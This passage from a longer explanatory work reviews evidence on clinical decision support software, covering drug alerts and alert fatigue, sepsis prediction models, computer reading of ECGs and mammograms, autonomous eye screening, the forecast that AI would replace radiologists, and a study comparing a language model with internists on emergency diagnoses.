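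Some of this improvement probably required no medical knowledge in the program, because typed orders prevent errors caused by misread handwriting. But computer ordering also created new opportunities for error. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel and colleagues, 2005) reported 22 of them at one hospital. For example, junior doctors used the doses listed on the screen as a guide to how much to prescribe, although the list reflected the sizes the pharmacy stocked.

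Most hospitals could not use such checks for many years because they still kept paper records. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) reports that fewer than 10% of American hospitals had electronic health records in 2008, and only 17% had computerised drug ordering. A 2009 law offered hospitals money to switch to electronic records, and by 2015, 75% had at least a basic one.

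### What the trials found

Researchers have run far more trials of reminders and alerts than of diagnostic programs. Hunt, Haynes and colleagues (1998), in *Effects of Computer-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Physician Performance*, reviewed 68 trials of decision support of all kinds. Systems that advised on treatment or prevention improved clinical practice in 33 of 45 trials, and systems for diagnosis did so in one of five trials. Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, did not find this surprising, because many patients already have an established diagnosis or one that a specific test will reveal. When a group of physicians got access to a database of medical literature for use in patient care, only 6% of their searches concerned diagnosis, while 41% concerned the choice of treatment.

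Seven years later, Garg, Adhikari and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance*, reviewed 100 trials. They counted a trial as a success if at least half of the outcomes it measured improved significantly. By this standard, clinicians did better in 16 of 21 trials of preventive reminders, 19 of 29 trials of drug dosing or prescribing systems, 23 of 37 trials of disease management systems, and 4 of 10 trials of diagnostic systems. Two of the successful diagnostic systems helped emergency departments recognise heart patients and reduced unnecessary admissions by 15%.

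In the same review, trials succeeded 74% of the time when the software's developers were among the study's authors, and 28% when they were not. Developers may have favoured their own systems, or they may have been better at installing them and persuading colleagues to use them. In either case, a hospital that buys the software cannot count on the higher success rate.

Counts of successful trials also do not show how large the improvements were. Kwan and colleagues measured this in 122 trials with more than 1.2 million patients, excluding specialised diagnostic systems. On average, decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In the typical control group, 39% of patients received that care, so decision support would raise the share to about 45%. Vaccination, test ordering and prescribing all improved by similar amounts.

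The gains varied widely around the average. A quarter of the trials reported gains of at least 10 points, and one reported 62. Gains were larger where few patients had been receiving the recommended care beforehand, and also in children's medicine, though only nine trials studied it. Even after allowing for both factors, Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. A hospital therefore cannot reliably predict whether a new reminder will be one of the very successful ones.

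The effects on patients' health are much smaller. In Kwan's review, 30 trials reported results such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure, had a blood clot or died. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and in a quarter of the trials results worsened by at least 0.7 points. Garg and colleagues found improvements in only 7 of the 52 trials that measured patient outcomes, and in none of the five that tested diagnostic systems. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, a review of 55 trials, found somewhat better results. Care improved in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it, and patient outcomes improved in 11 of 36, but most of those outcomes were indirect measures rather than major illness or death.

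A reminder can be worthwhile even if no trial detects an effect on health. Suppose a reminder leads 6 more patients in every 100 to take a drug, and the drug prevents a stroke in 1 of every 20 people who take it. The reminder then prevents 3 strokes per 1,000 patients. If 10% of patients would have a stroke without the reminder, a trial would need about 150,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. For a cheap reminder about an effective vaccine, it is reasonable to rely on the evidence for the vaccine instead of requiring a trial to show that the reminder improves health. This argument is weaker for a reminder about a test that may not change anybody's treatment.

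Sometimes the main problem was something other than a wrong decision. Wyatt describes a program to advise on patients with chest pain in an emergency department, where treatment was often slow. Most of the delay came from a shortage of beds in the cardiac unit, so better advice hardly helped.

Newer methods have not yet changed this. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to May 2026 and report in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* that AI models do well on stored hospital data, but that few hospitals have given them to clinicians and measured the effect on care. Kwan and colleagues had warned that even the best algorithm would have to reach clinicians through an alert, and that clinicians' responses to alerts would limit its benefit.

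### The arithmetic of false alarms

An alert for a rare condition will often be wrong, even if the program is fairly accurate. Suppose a program checks 1,000 hospital patients for a dangerous condition that 2% of them have. It flags 80% of the patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

The program flags 16 of the 20 patients who have the condition and misses 4. It also flags 98, or 10%, of the 980 who do not have it. The positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) is therefore 16 / 114, or 14%. A nurse who checks every alert will find about six false alarms for each real case.

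Better sensitivity would hardly reduce this problem. If the program caught all 20 cases, the positive predictive value would rise only to 17%. Raising specificity to 95% would halve the false alarms and raise the positive predictive value to 25%. The proportion of patients who are ill matters even more. In a unit where 10% have the condition, the original program would produce 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, a positive predictive value of 47%. Software that is useful in intensive care can therefore produce too many false alarms on an ordinary ward.

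### Overrides and alert fatigue

Clinicians override most of the drug alerts they see. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found override rates of 49% to 96% in published studies. One reason is that the systems have so many rules. The 36 primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* used a system with about 5,000 rules for drug interactions alone.

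An override can be the right decision, as it was for the schoolteacher. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode about half of all alerts, and judged about half of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients with poor kidney function at nearly the same rate, 77% and 78%. But the researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides.

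This is consistent with alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing many unhelpful ones. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* attributes this fatigue to the time and mental energy that irrelevant alerts consume. The override figures alone cannot prove that fatigue was the cause, since physicians may also have disagreed with the kidney advice or not understood it. But if a false alarm makes the next real warning easier to ignore, it does more harm than wasting the few seconds needed to dismiss it.

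Trials rarely report whether clinicians used the advice. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies gave this information. According to the Healthcare Economist blog's summary, clinicians in those studies used the systems 34.2% of the time. Some trials with disappointing results may therefore have tested good advice that few clinicians followed.

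### Predicting sepsis

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, seems well suited to an alert. It is a leading cause of death in hospital, early treatment helps, and the first signs can be hard to notice. In 2018 Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that calculated a sepsis risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

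In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published the best-known outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in 6.6% of them. At the alert threshold the researchers chose, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and these figures imply that it flagged about 18% of all stays.

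Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, much better than the 0.63 the Michigan researchers found. This measure is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests from 11 sites and found an average of 0.65.

One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. He objected in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to establish when sepsis began. Timing matters because even an accurate alert is useless once the physician has begun treatment. The model also used antibiotic orders as evidence of sepsis, so some of its high scores may have reflected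 a physician's existing suspicion.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model. The revised model was better at every site, and it still performed fairly well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

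False alarms remained common. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The model also gave no reliable score during a patient's first hour in hospital, before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then, who made up 30% of cases at Michigan. If these patients count as missed, the threshold meant to catch 60% of cases there would catch only about 42%.

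Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised model at hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing the scores to clinicians. Their results are close to those in the invented example above. Of 198,494 encounters, 2.9% involved sepsis. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of the cases with a positive predictive value of 11%, so staff would have had to check about nine patients to find one with sepsis. Under a stricter definition, 1.2% of encounters involved sepsis, and the positive predictive value fell to 7%.

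Any such test also depends partly on clinicians' behaviour. Wong and colleagues identified cases from orders for cultures and antibiotics, together with signs of organ damage. If clinicians never suspected an infection, the case did not count, even if the model missed it too. Because staff were already seeing the alerts, a false alarm could also prompt orders that made it look correct. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the revised model came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

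Neither 2026 study measured whether patients did better. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina and colleagues, 2024) did, for COMPOSER, a model that alerted nurses in two San Diego emergency departments. After the model was introduced, the share of patients with sepsis who died in hospital was 1.9 percentage points lower than the researchers expected without it, a relative fall of 17%. The share who received all the recommended early treatment rose by 5 percentage points. The study compared results before and after the model's introduction and began during the COVID-19 pandemic, when much else in hospitals was changing, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

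Tarabichi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration*, reported a small randomised trial in Cleveland of Epic's original model, which had performed very badly at Michigan. The trial included about 600 emergency patients whom the model had flagged. For half of them, the system displayed the warning to clinicians and also notified a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more of the next four weeks alive and out of hospital. This single trial at one hospital is not conclusive, but it suggests that even a mediocre model can help if someone is responsible for acting on its warnings.

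### What designers change

Designers have tried many ways to make alerts more useful. Kwan and colleagues compared trials of systems with a given feature to trials of systems without it.

| Feature | Trials with it, out of 122 | Difference in gain, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians must acknowledge the alert and record a reason for their decision | 20 | 4.8 (0.1 to 9.6) |
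| Clinicians can carry out the advice from within the alert | 58 | 4.4 (0.9 to 7.9) |
| The alert interrupts other work until clinicians respond | 55 | 3.2 (-0.4 to 6.7) |
| Designers considered alert fatigue | 17 | 1.7 (-3.5 to 6.8) |
| Users helped to develop the system | 7 | 0.1 (-7.3 to 7.5) |
| The screen includes supporting information | 53 | -1.1 (-4.7 to 2.5) |

The evidence is best for letting the physician order the overdue test with one click, which also saves time. But the systems differed in many other ways, and the reviewers examined more than two dozen features of the systems and trials, so one or two could look helpful by chance. None of the design features remained in their final statistical model. Garg and colleagues found that systems that prompted clinicians automatically succeeded in 73% of trials, compared with 47% for systems that clinicians had to open themselves.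 Automatic prompts are one reason reminders did better than consultations like MYCIN's, but they also cause alert fatigue.

Many hospitals therefore interrupt physicians only for the most serious warnings. At the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, the software sorts drug interactions into three levels, and physicians have to give a reason only when they override a warning at the most severe level (*Development and implementation of "Check of Medication Appropriateness"*). *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same interaction rules. Physicians accepted 29% of moderately severe warnings at the hospital that sorted alerts by severity, and 10% at the one that displayed them all alike. Sorting does not guarantee better care, however. In the randomised trial reported in *Computerized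 clinical decision support system for diabetes in primary care*, a Belgian system displayed urgent reminders in red, important ones in yellow and the rest in grey, but did not improve diabetes care.

A stricter approach is to make an alert almost impossible to override. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom et al., 2010) reports a trial of this approach on orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it cause bleeding. Physicians who met the near-block gave up the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. Physicians need to be able to override alerts because a rule that cannot take account of the whole patient will sometimes be wrong.

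For sepsis, a hospital can raise the score that triggers an alert, which reduces false alarms but misses more cases. It has to choose that score from its own data, because the score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. It can also suppress repeat alerts about the same patient for eight hours. Wong and colleagues calculated that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate. They also suggested having nurses screen patients at the bedside after an alert, so that physicians would hear mainly about those who looked ill, although the nurses would still have to check the false alarms.

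Other changes involve the work around the alert. Kouri and colleagues found that clinicians used systems more when designers had checked whether the necessary patient data were available and accurate, and when they had dealt with other obstacles to the recommended action. Kwan and colleagues give the example of a pop-up that lists the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic. The physician who sees it may be trying to keep a very sick patient from getting worse, and is unlikely to be thinking about antibiotic resistance in the wider population. Kwan and colleagues thought a hospital programme to oversee antibiotic use would probably achieve more.

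## Reading images and heart tracings

A sepsis alert depends on what staff have entered in the record. Heart tracings and digital X-rays avoid much of that problem because a program can analyse the equipment's data directly. Nobody has to decide whether a neck is stiff or find the program's term for a headache. If entering findings was the main obstacle to replacing physicians, computers should have replaced them first in this part of medicine.

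### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Some early programs measured the height and duration of each wave and ran the measurements through a decision tree, while others compared the tracing with stored examples. According to *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL*, a case report with a short history of the subject, computer reading entered clinical use in the early 1970s. Today the machine usually prints its interpretation at the top of the tracing before a physician sees it. A physician then checks the interpretation and corrects any errors, a step known as over-reading.

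Willems and colleagues (1991), in *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer Programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms*, compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on 1,220 tracings. Other evidence had established the patients' heart conditions, so the correct answers did not depend on the cardiologists' opinions. The median program was right 69.7% of the time and the median cardiologist 76.3%, and the best programs nearly matched the best cardiologists. But the first person to see a tracing is often not a cardiologist. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites a pooled analysis in which median accuracy was 74.9% for cardiologists and 42% for medical students. The tests differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable with those for the programs, but a very junior doctor may well read tracings less accurately than a program.

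The error rate varies greatly with the condition. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose tracings the software had labelled with one of these two abnormal rhythms, which raise the risk of stroke. The label was wrong in 89 patients (9%). Physicians corrected 53 of these errors (about 60%) and missed 36, and 12 patients took anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding, for a condition they did not have. The study did not look for patients whose abnormal rhythm the software had missed.

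In detecting heart attacks, missed cases can be a larger problem than false alarms. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes a test of a computer program on 200 tracings recorded before patients reached hospital. Half came from patients with the kind of heart attack that requires doctors to reopen a blocked artery at once. The program raised no false alarms but identified only 58 of the 100 heart attacks. When it missed one, it most often reported that the data were too poor to interpret or that the tracing was abnormal in some unconfirmed way. Such a message is fairly harmless if a paramedic or physician then reads the tracing. If the program alone had decided whom to send for treatment, 42 patients would have gone without it.

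*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* found that software misread more than a third of the tracings from 526 patients, counting all kinds of abnormality. A Japanese task force wrote in its *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* that accuracy had improved gradually over half a century but still did not satisfy specialists. Newer programs that learn from examples can also find things physicians do not see. Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, describes one at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, that uses an ECG to pick out patients likely to develop atrial fibrillation later. This is a new use for the tracing, and physicians still have to check the software's ordinary readings.

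### Computer-aided detection in mammography

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast, and screening programmes use it to look for cancer in women without symptoms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms in 1998. A radiologist, a physician who specialises in medical imaging, looked at the images first and then switched on the program's marks of possible tumours. The radiologist decided whether any mark justified recalling the woman for more tests.

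In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payment for mammograms read with such software. By 2008 radiologists were using it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The evidence at that point came mainly from small studies and tests on stored images.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) covered about 429,000 mammograms from 222,000 women at 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so the number of healthy women recalled rose from 98 to 128 in every 1,000. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20.

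*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) answered most of the possible objection that earlier results came from early versions of the software, used on film by radiologists still learning to work with it. The study covered more than 625,000 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms whether or not they used the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without, and specificity was practically the same. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, each tended to miss more cancers when using it.

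One likely reason is the number of false marks. Suppose the program puts two marks on a typical normal examination and 1 woman in 200 has cancer. A radiologist would then have to dismiss about 400 false marks for each cancer, and could easily dismiss a correct one too. Some radiologists may also have looked less carefully at unmarked areas, and researchers have since tested this possibility in experiments on how people reading images use a machine's advice. Most clinics in the country had bought the software before anyone could show that it helped patients, and Medicare's extra payment gave them a reason to keep using it.

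### The MASAI trial

Newer mammography programs are neural networks trained on large collections of images from women whose later diagnoses are known. They mark suspicious areas and also give the whole examination a risk score, which a screening programme can use to decide how much human review each woman's images receive.

The best test of this approach is MASAI, a randomised trial at four Swedish screening sites. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, as in much of Europe. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with an AI system called Transpara. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues,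 2026) added the two-year follow-up.

Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to finish their own reading before turning on the software's marks. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the AI had made an obvious mistake. Hernström and colleagues report that the software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which then went to ordinary double reading.

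| | Reading with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms. Earlier computer-aided detection had not brought similar improvements.

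Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are the trial's main measure because they include the tumours that screening missed. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI. The plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its aim but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

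It is also somewhat uncertain how much the extra detection helps. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra tumours would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, because the next screening might have caught them when they were larger or had spread. But some might never have caused harm, and the women who had them would be treated needlessly. Reassuringly, the extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer did not increase. The trial has not shown whether fewer women die.

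The 44% saving also depends on each mammogram having been read twice before. In the United States one radiologist usually reads a mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove.

### Second reader, sorter or sole reader

MASAI used AI to decide which examinations needed two radiologists. A programme can instead use AI as a second reader, replacing one of the two. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study tried this on about 55,000 women. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. This approach is cautious because a radiologist still reads every examination, but that also means it can save at most half the readings. Staff also need time to settle disagreements between the radiologist and the AI.

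Some screening programmes add AI without removing any radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, cites a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, with no rise in recalls. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, German screening still required two independent radiologists. Better detection therefore could not reduce the number needed.

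Making the AI the sole reader of some or all mammograms saves radiologists the most work. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported in 2023 that the AI alone did about as well as two radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD. A less drastic plan lets the AI clear only the examinations it scores as low risk. Since well over 90% of screening mammograms are normal, this could remove much of the work. A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), tested the plan on 31,301 women. Two radiologists read every mammogram as usual. In parallel, the researchers tried a second strategy, in which the AI cleared the low-risk examinations and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. It also raised recalls by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's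 limit.

Suppose a programme adopted that strategy for 100,000 women and the AI cleared 60,000 of them. If 1 in 5,000 of the cleared women had a tumour that a radiologist would have seen, the programme would miss 12 cancers that it now finds. Based on the Spanish figures, it would still find about 100 more cancers overall than it does now. A health minister might readily accept that trade, but it would be hard to explain to the 12 women whose cancers were missed.

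The AI also has to keep working after the trial ends. In a test on about 116,000 stored examinations from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), Google's mammography system caught more cancers than the first radiologist had. But when the researchers ran it at 12 working sites, the new examinations differed enough from the old ones to require a new threshold for flagging cases (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). A radiologist who reads every case may notice if the AI begins flagging too many women, but if it begins clearing too many, the error may go unnoticed until the cancers appear.

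In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won European certification for a program that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads the others. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes this as the first such clearance anywhere. The system sets a separate threshold for each site and monitors for changes such as new X-ray equipment, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Certification permits this use, but each screening programme still has to decide whether to adopt it.

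### Eye screening without a physician

Since 2018, computers have screened for diabetic eye disease without a physician reviewing the images. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, but early treatment can prevent blindness. Doctors therefore advise regular eye examinations, which many people with diabetes skip. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that reads retinal photographs taken in a primary care office and recommends either referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in a year.

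In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the program on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a few hours' training. A specialist reading centre made the reference diagnoses from more extensive photographs and scans. The program had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and it produced a result for 96% of patients.

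Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people tested have the disease. The program would refer 87 of them and send 13 home for a year, and it would refer about 84 healthy people unnecessarily. These errors are easier to accept than a missed heart attack. The damage usually develops slowly, so next year's test may catch it in time, and an unnecessary referral leads only to an eye examination that doctors recommend anyway. The program also checks only for diabetic damage, so a patient with glaucoma, another cause of blindness, could correctly test negative.

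Usable photographs can be hard to get outside a trial. When Google tried a similar program in Thai clinics, the program rejected 21% of the images as too poor to read, partly because nurses were taking them in badly lit rooms. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean losing a day's work (Beede et al., 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*).

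The main benefit may be that more people get tested. In a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues (2024), *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-Up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth*, all the young people offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had an examination within six months. Most of the AI tests would not otherwise have happened, and patients with damage were referred to eye doctors.

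Few American clinics had adopted such tests five years after the authorisation. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 billion claims and found only about 15,000 for AI retinal examinations up to June 2023, although more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. The count leaves out tests that clinics did not bill separately, and a specific billing code had existed only since 2021, but even if the true number were ten times higher, very few patients would have been tested this way.

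### The forecast about radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy*, quotes him as adding that "we've got plenty of radiologists already" and that hospitals should stop training more. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, rightly separates the prediction about the technology from the advice about training.

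Hinton's prediction was nearly right for screening mammograms. Within seven years, an AI system had matched a pair of radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He expected radiologists working with AI to read most images within a few years.

The advice was bad. Radiology training in the United States often takes five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped admitting trainees in 2016, almost no new radiologists would have qualified after about 2022. The number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 one recruiting site counted 7,469 open posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.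 Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models across its departments, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since the forecast. The American College of Radiology expects the national supply to grow by another 26% over 30 years, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business).

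Britain has a worse shortage. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which every radiology department answered, estimates that the country has 2,313 fewer full-time consultants than it needs, a shortfall of 32%. The college represents radiologists and wants more of them, so its estimate of need may be too high. Still, departments spent £362 million in 2025 on outside firms, extra shifts and temporary staff to get scans read. That year, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze, so a shortage of radiologists does not always mean there are jobs for them.

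Imaging technologists, who operate the scanners, are scarce too. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, report that the San Francisco Bay Area lacks 600 of them. Technologists also position patients for scans, which software that reads the images cannot do.

### Why the work did not shrink

One explanation is that demand grew faster than machines could reduce the work. American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. In Britain, the number of complex scans such as CT and MRI rose by 9% in the latest year, while the workforce grew by 4.3%. A tool that cut the time needed for each scan by 8% would have offset only that year's growth. Some of the demand comes from AI, which has made scanning faster and cheaper, and some comes from scans that the Royal College thinks patients do not need. But growing demand cannot be the whole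 explanation, because hospitals could have met it by buying more software if machines could read scans on their own.

Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, pointed Quiroz-Gutierrez instead to radiologists' other work, which includes advising surgeons, talking to patients, and performing procedures such as guiding a needle into a tumour. These tasks explain why radiologists would not disappear, but they explain less well why hospitals cannot find enough of them. If reading took half of a radiologist's day and a machine did all of it, a department could manage with far fewer radiologists unless their other work doubled.

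The most obvious reason seems to be that the tools have saved little reading time, according to radiology departments' own reports. In Britain, 75% of these departments use AI, but only one in five say it has reduced their workload. Among those using it to help interpret images, nearly three quarters report no effect. Charles Kahn, a radiologist who edits a journal on AI in radiology, told Lohr that the tools mostly "look for one thing". If the schoolteacher with suspected meningitis had a brain scan, a program that detects bleeding might correctly find none, but a radiologist would still have to check that result and look for an abscess, a tumour or swelling. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to sort the true detections from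 the false ones.

A narrow tool can save time when it completes a whole task. At the Mayo Clinic, the radiologist Theodora Potretzke used to measure kidneys largely by hand on the screen. A program she helped design now measures them in one click, saving her 15 to 30 minutes each time, though she still interprets the result.

Rules and payment also keep physicians involved. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be responsible for a diagnosis that a machine missed. These rules have probably made little difference for most scans so far, because no tool could have read the whole scan alone. They matter most in breast screening, where the question is narrow, most images are normal, and trials suggest that a machine could clear many of them.

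## Language models that diagnose on their own

Most image-reading programs perform one narrow task, such as checking a mammogram for a tumour. A language model can attempt a diagnosis in any specialty if the case is described in words. Researchers have tested how well several models do this without a physician's help.

### What replaced the knowledge base

INTERNIST-I's builders spent 15 person-years writing profiles of about 500 diseases. Developers of language models instead train a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, some of it medical, and then train it further to give useful answers. The model's information about meningitis is spread across billions of numbers, none of which works like a rule or an evoking strength. Some newer models, including the o1 series that OpenAI began releasing in September 2024, are reasoning models, which work through a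 problem at length before answering.

A physician can paste in the schoolteacher's notes unedited, and the model can cover meningitis, migraine and bleeding around the brain in one answer.

Nobody can read a language model's knowledge and correct it line by line. When a user typed WHY, MYCIN displayed the rule it was applying. A language model will also explain its answer, often persuasively, but it generates the explanation the same way it generates the answer, so the explanation may not show how it reached the diagnosis. Aldo Faisal, a professor at Imperial College London who leads a competing project, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that models still make things up in confident language, and that a wrong answer is more dangerous the more fluent it is.

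### Seventy-six emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared o1 with two experienced internists, using unedited hospital notes on 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They picked the patients at random from a two-week period, including only those admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care, according to an earlier version of their paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024).

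The model and the two physicians read the same notes from three points in each patient's visit, listing up to five possible diagnoses at each point. Two other internists first worked out the final diagnosis from the whole record, including later visits, and then scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. Software had put all the lists into the same format to hide their source. Asked who or what had written each list, one scorer answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

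The table gives the number of patients for whom the list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Evaluation by the emergency physician | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
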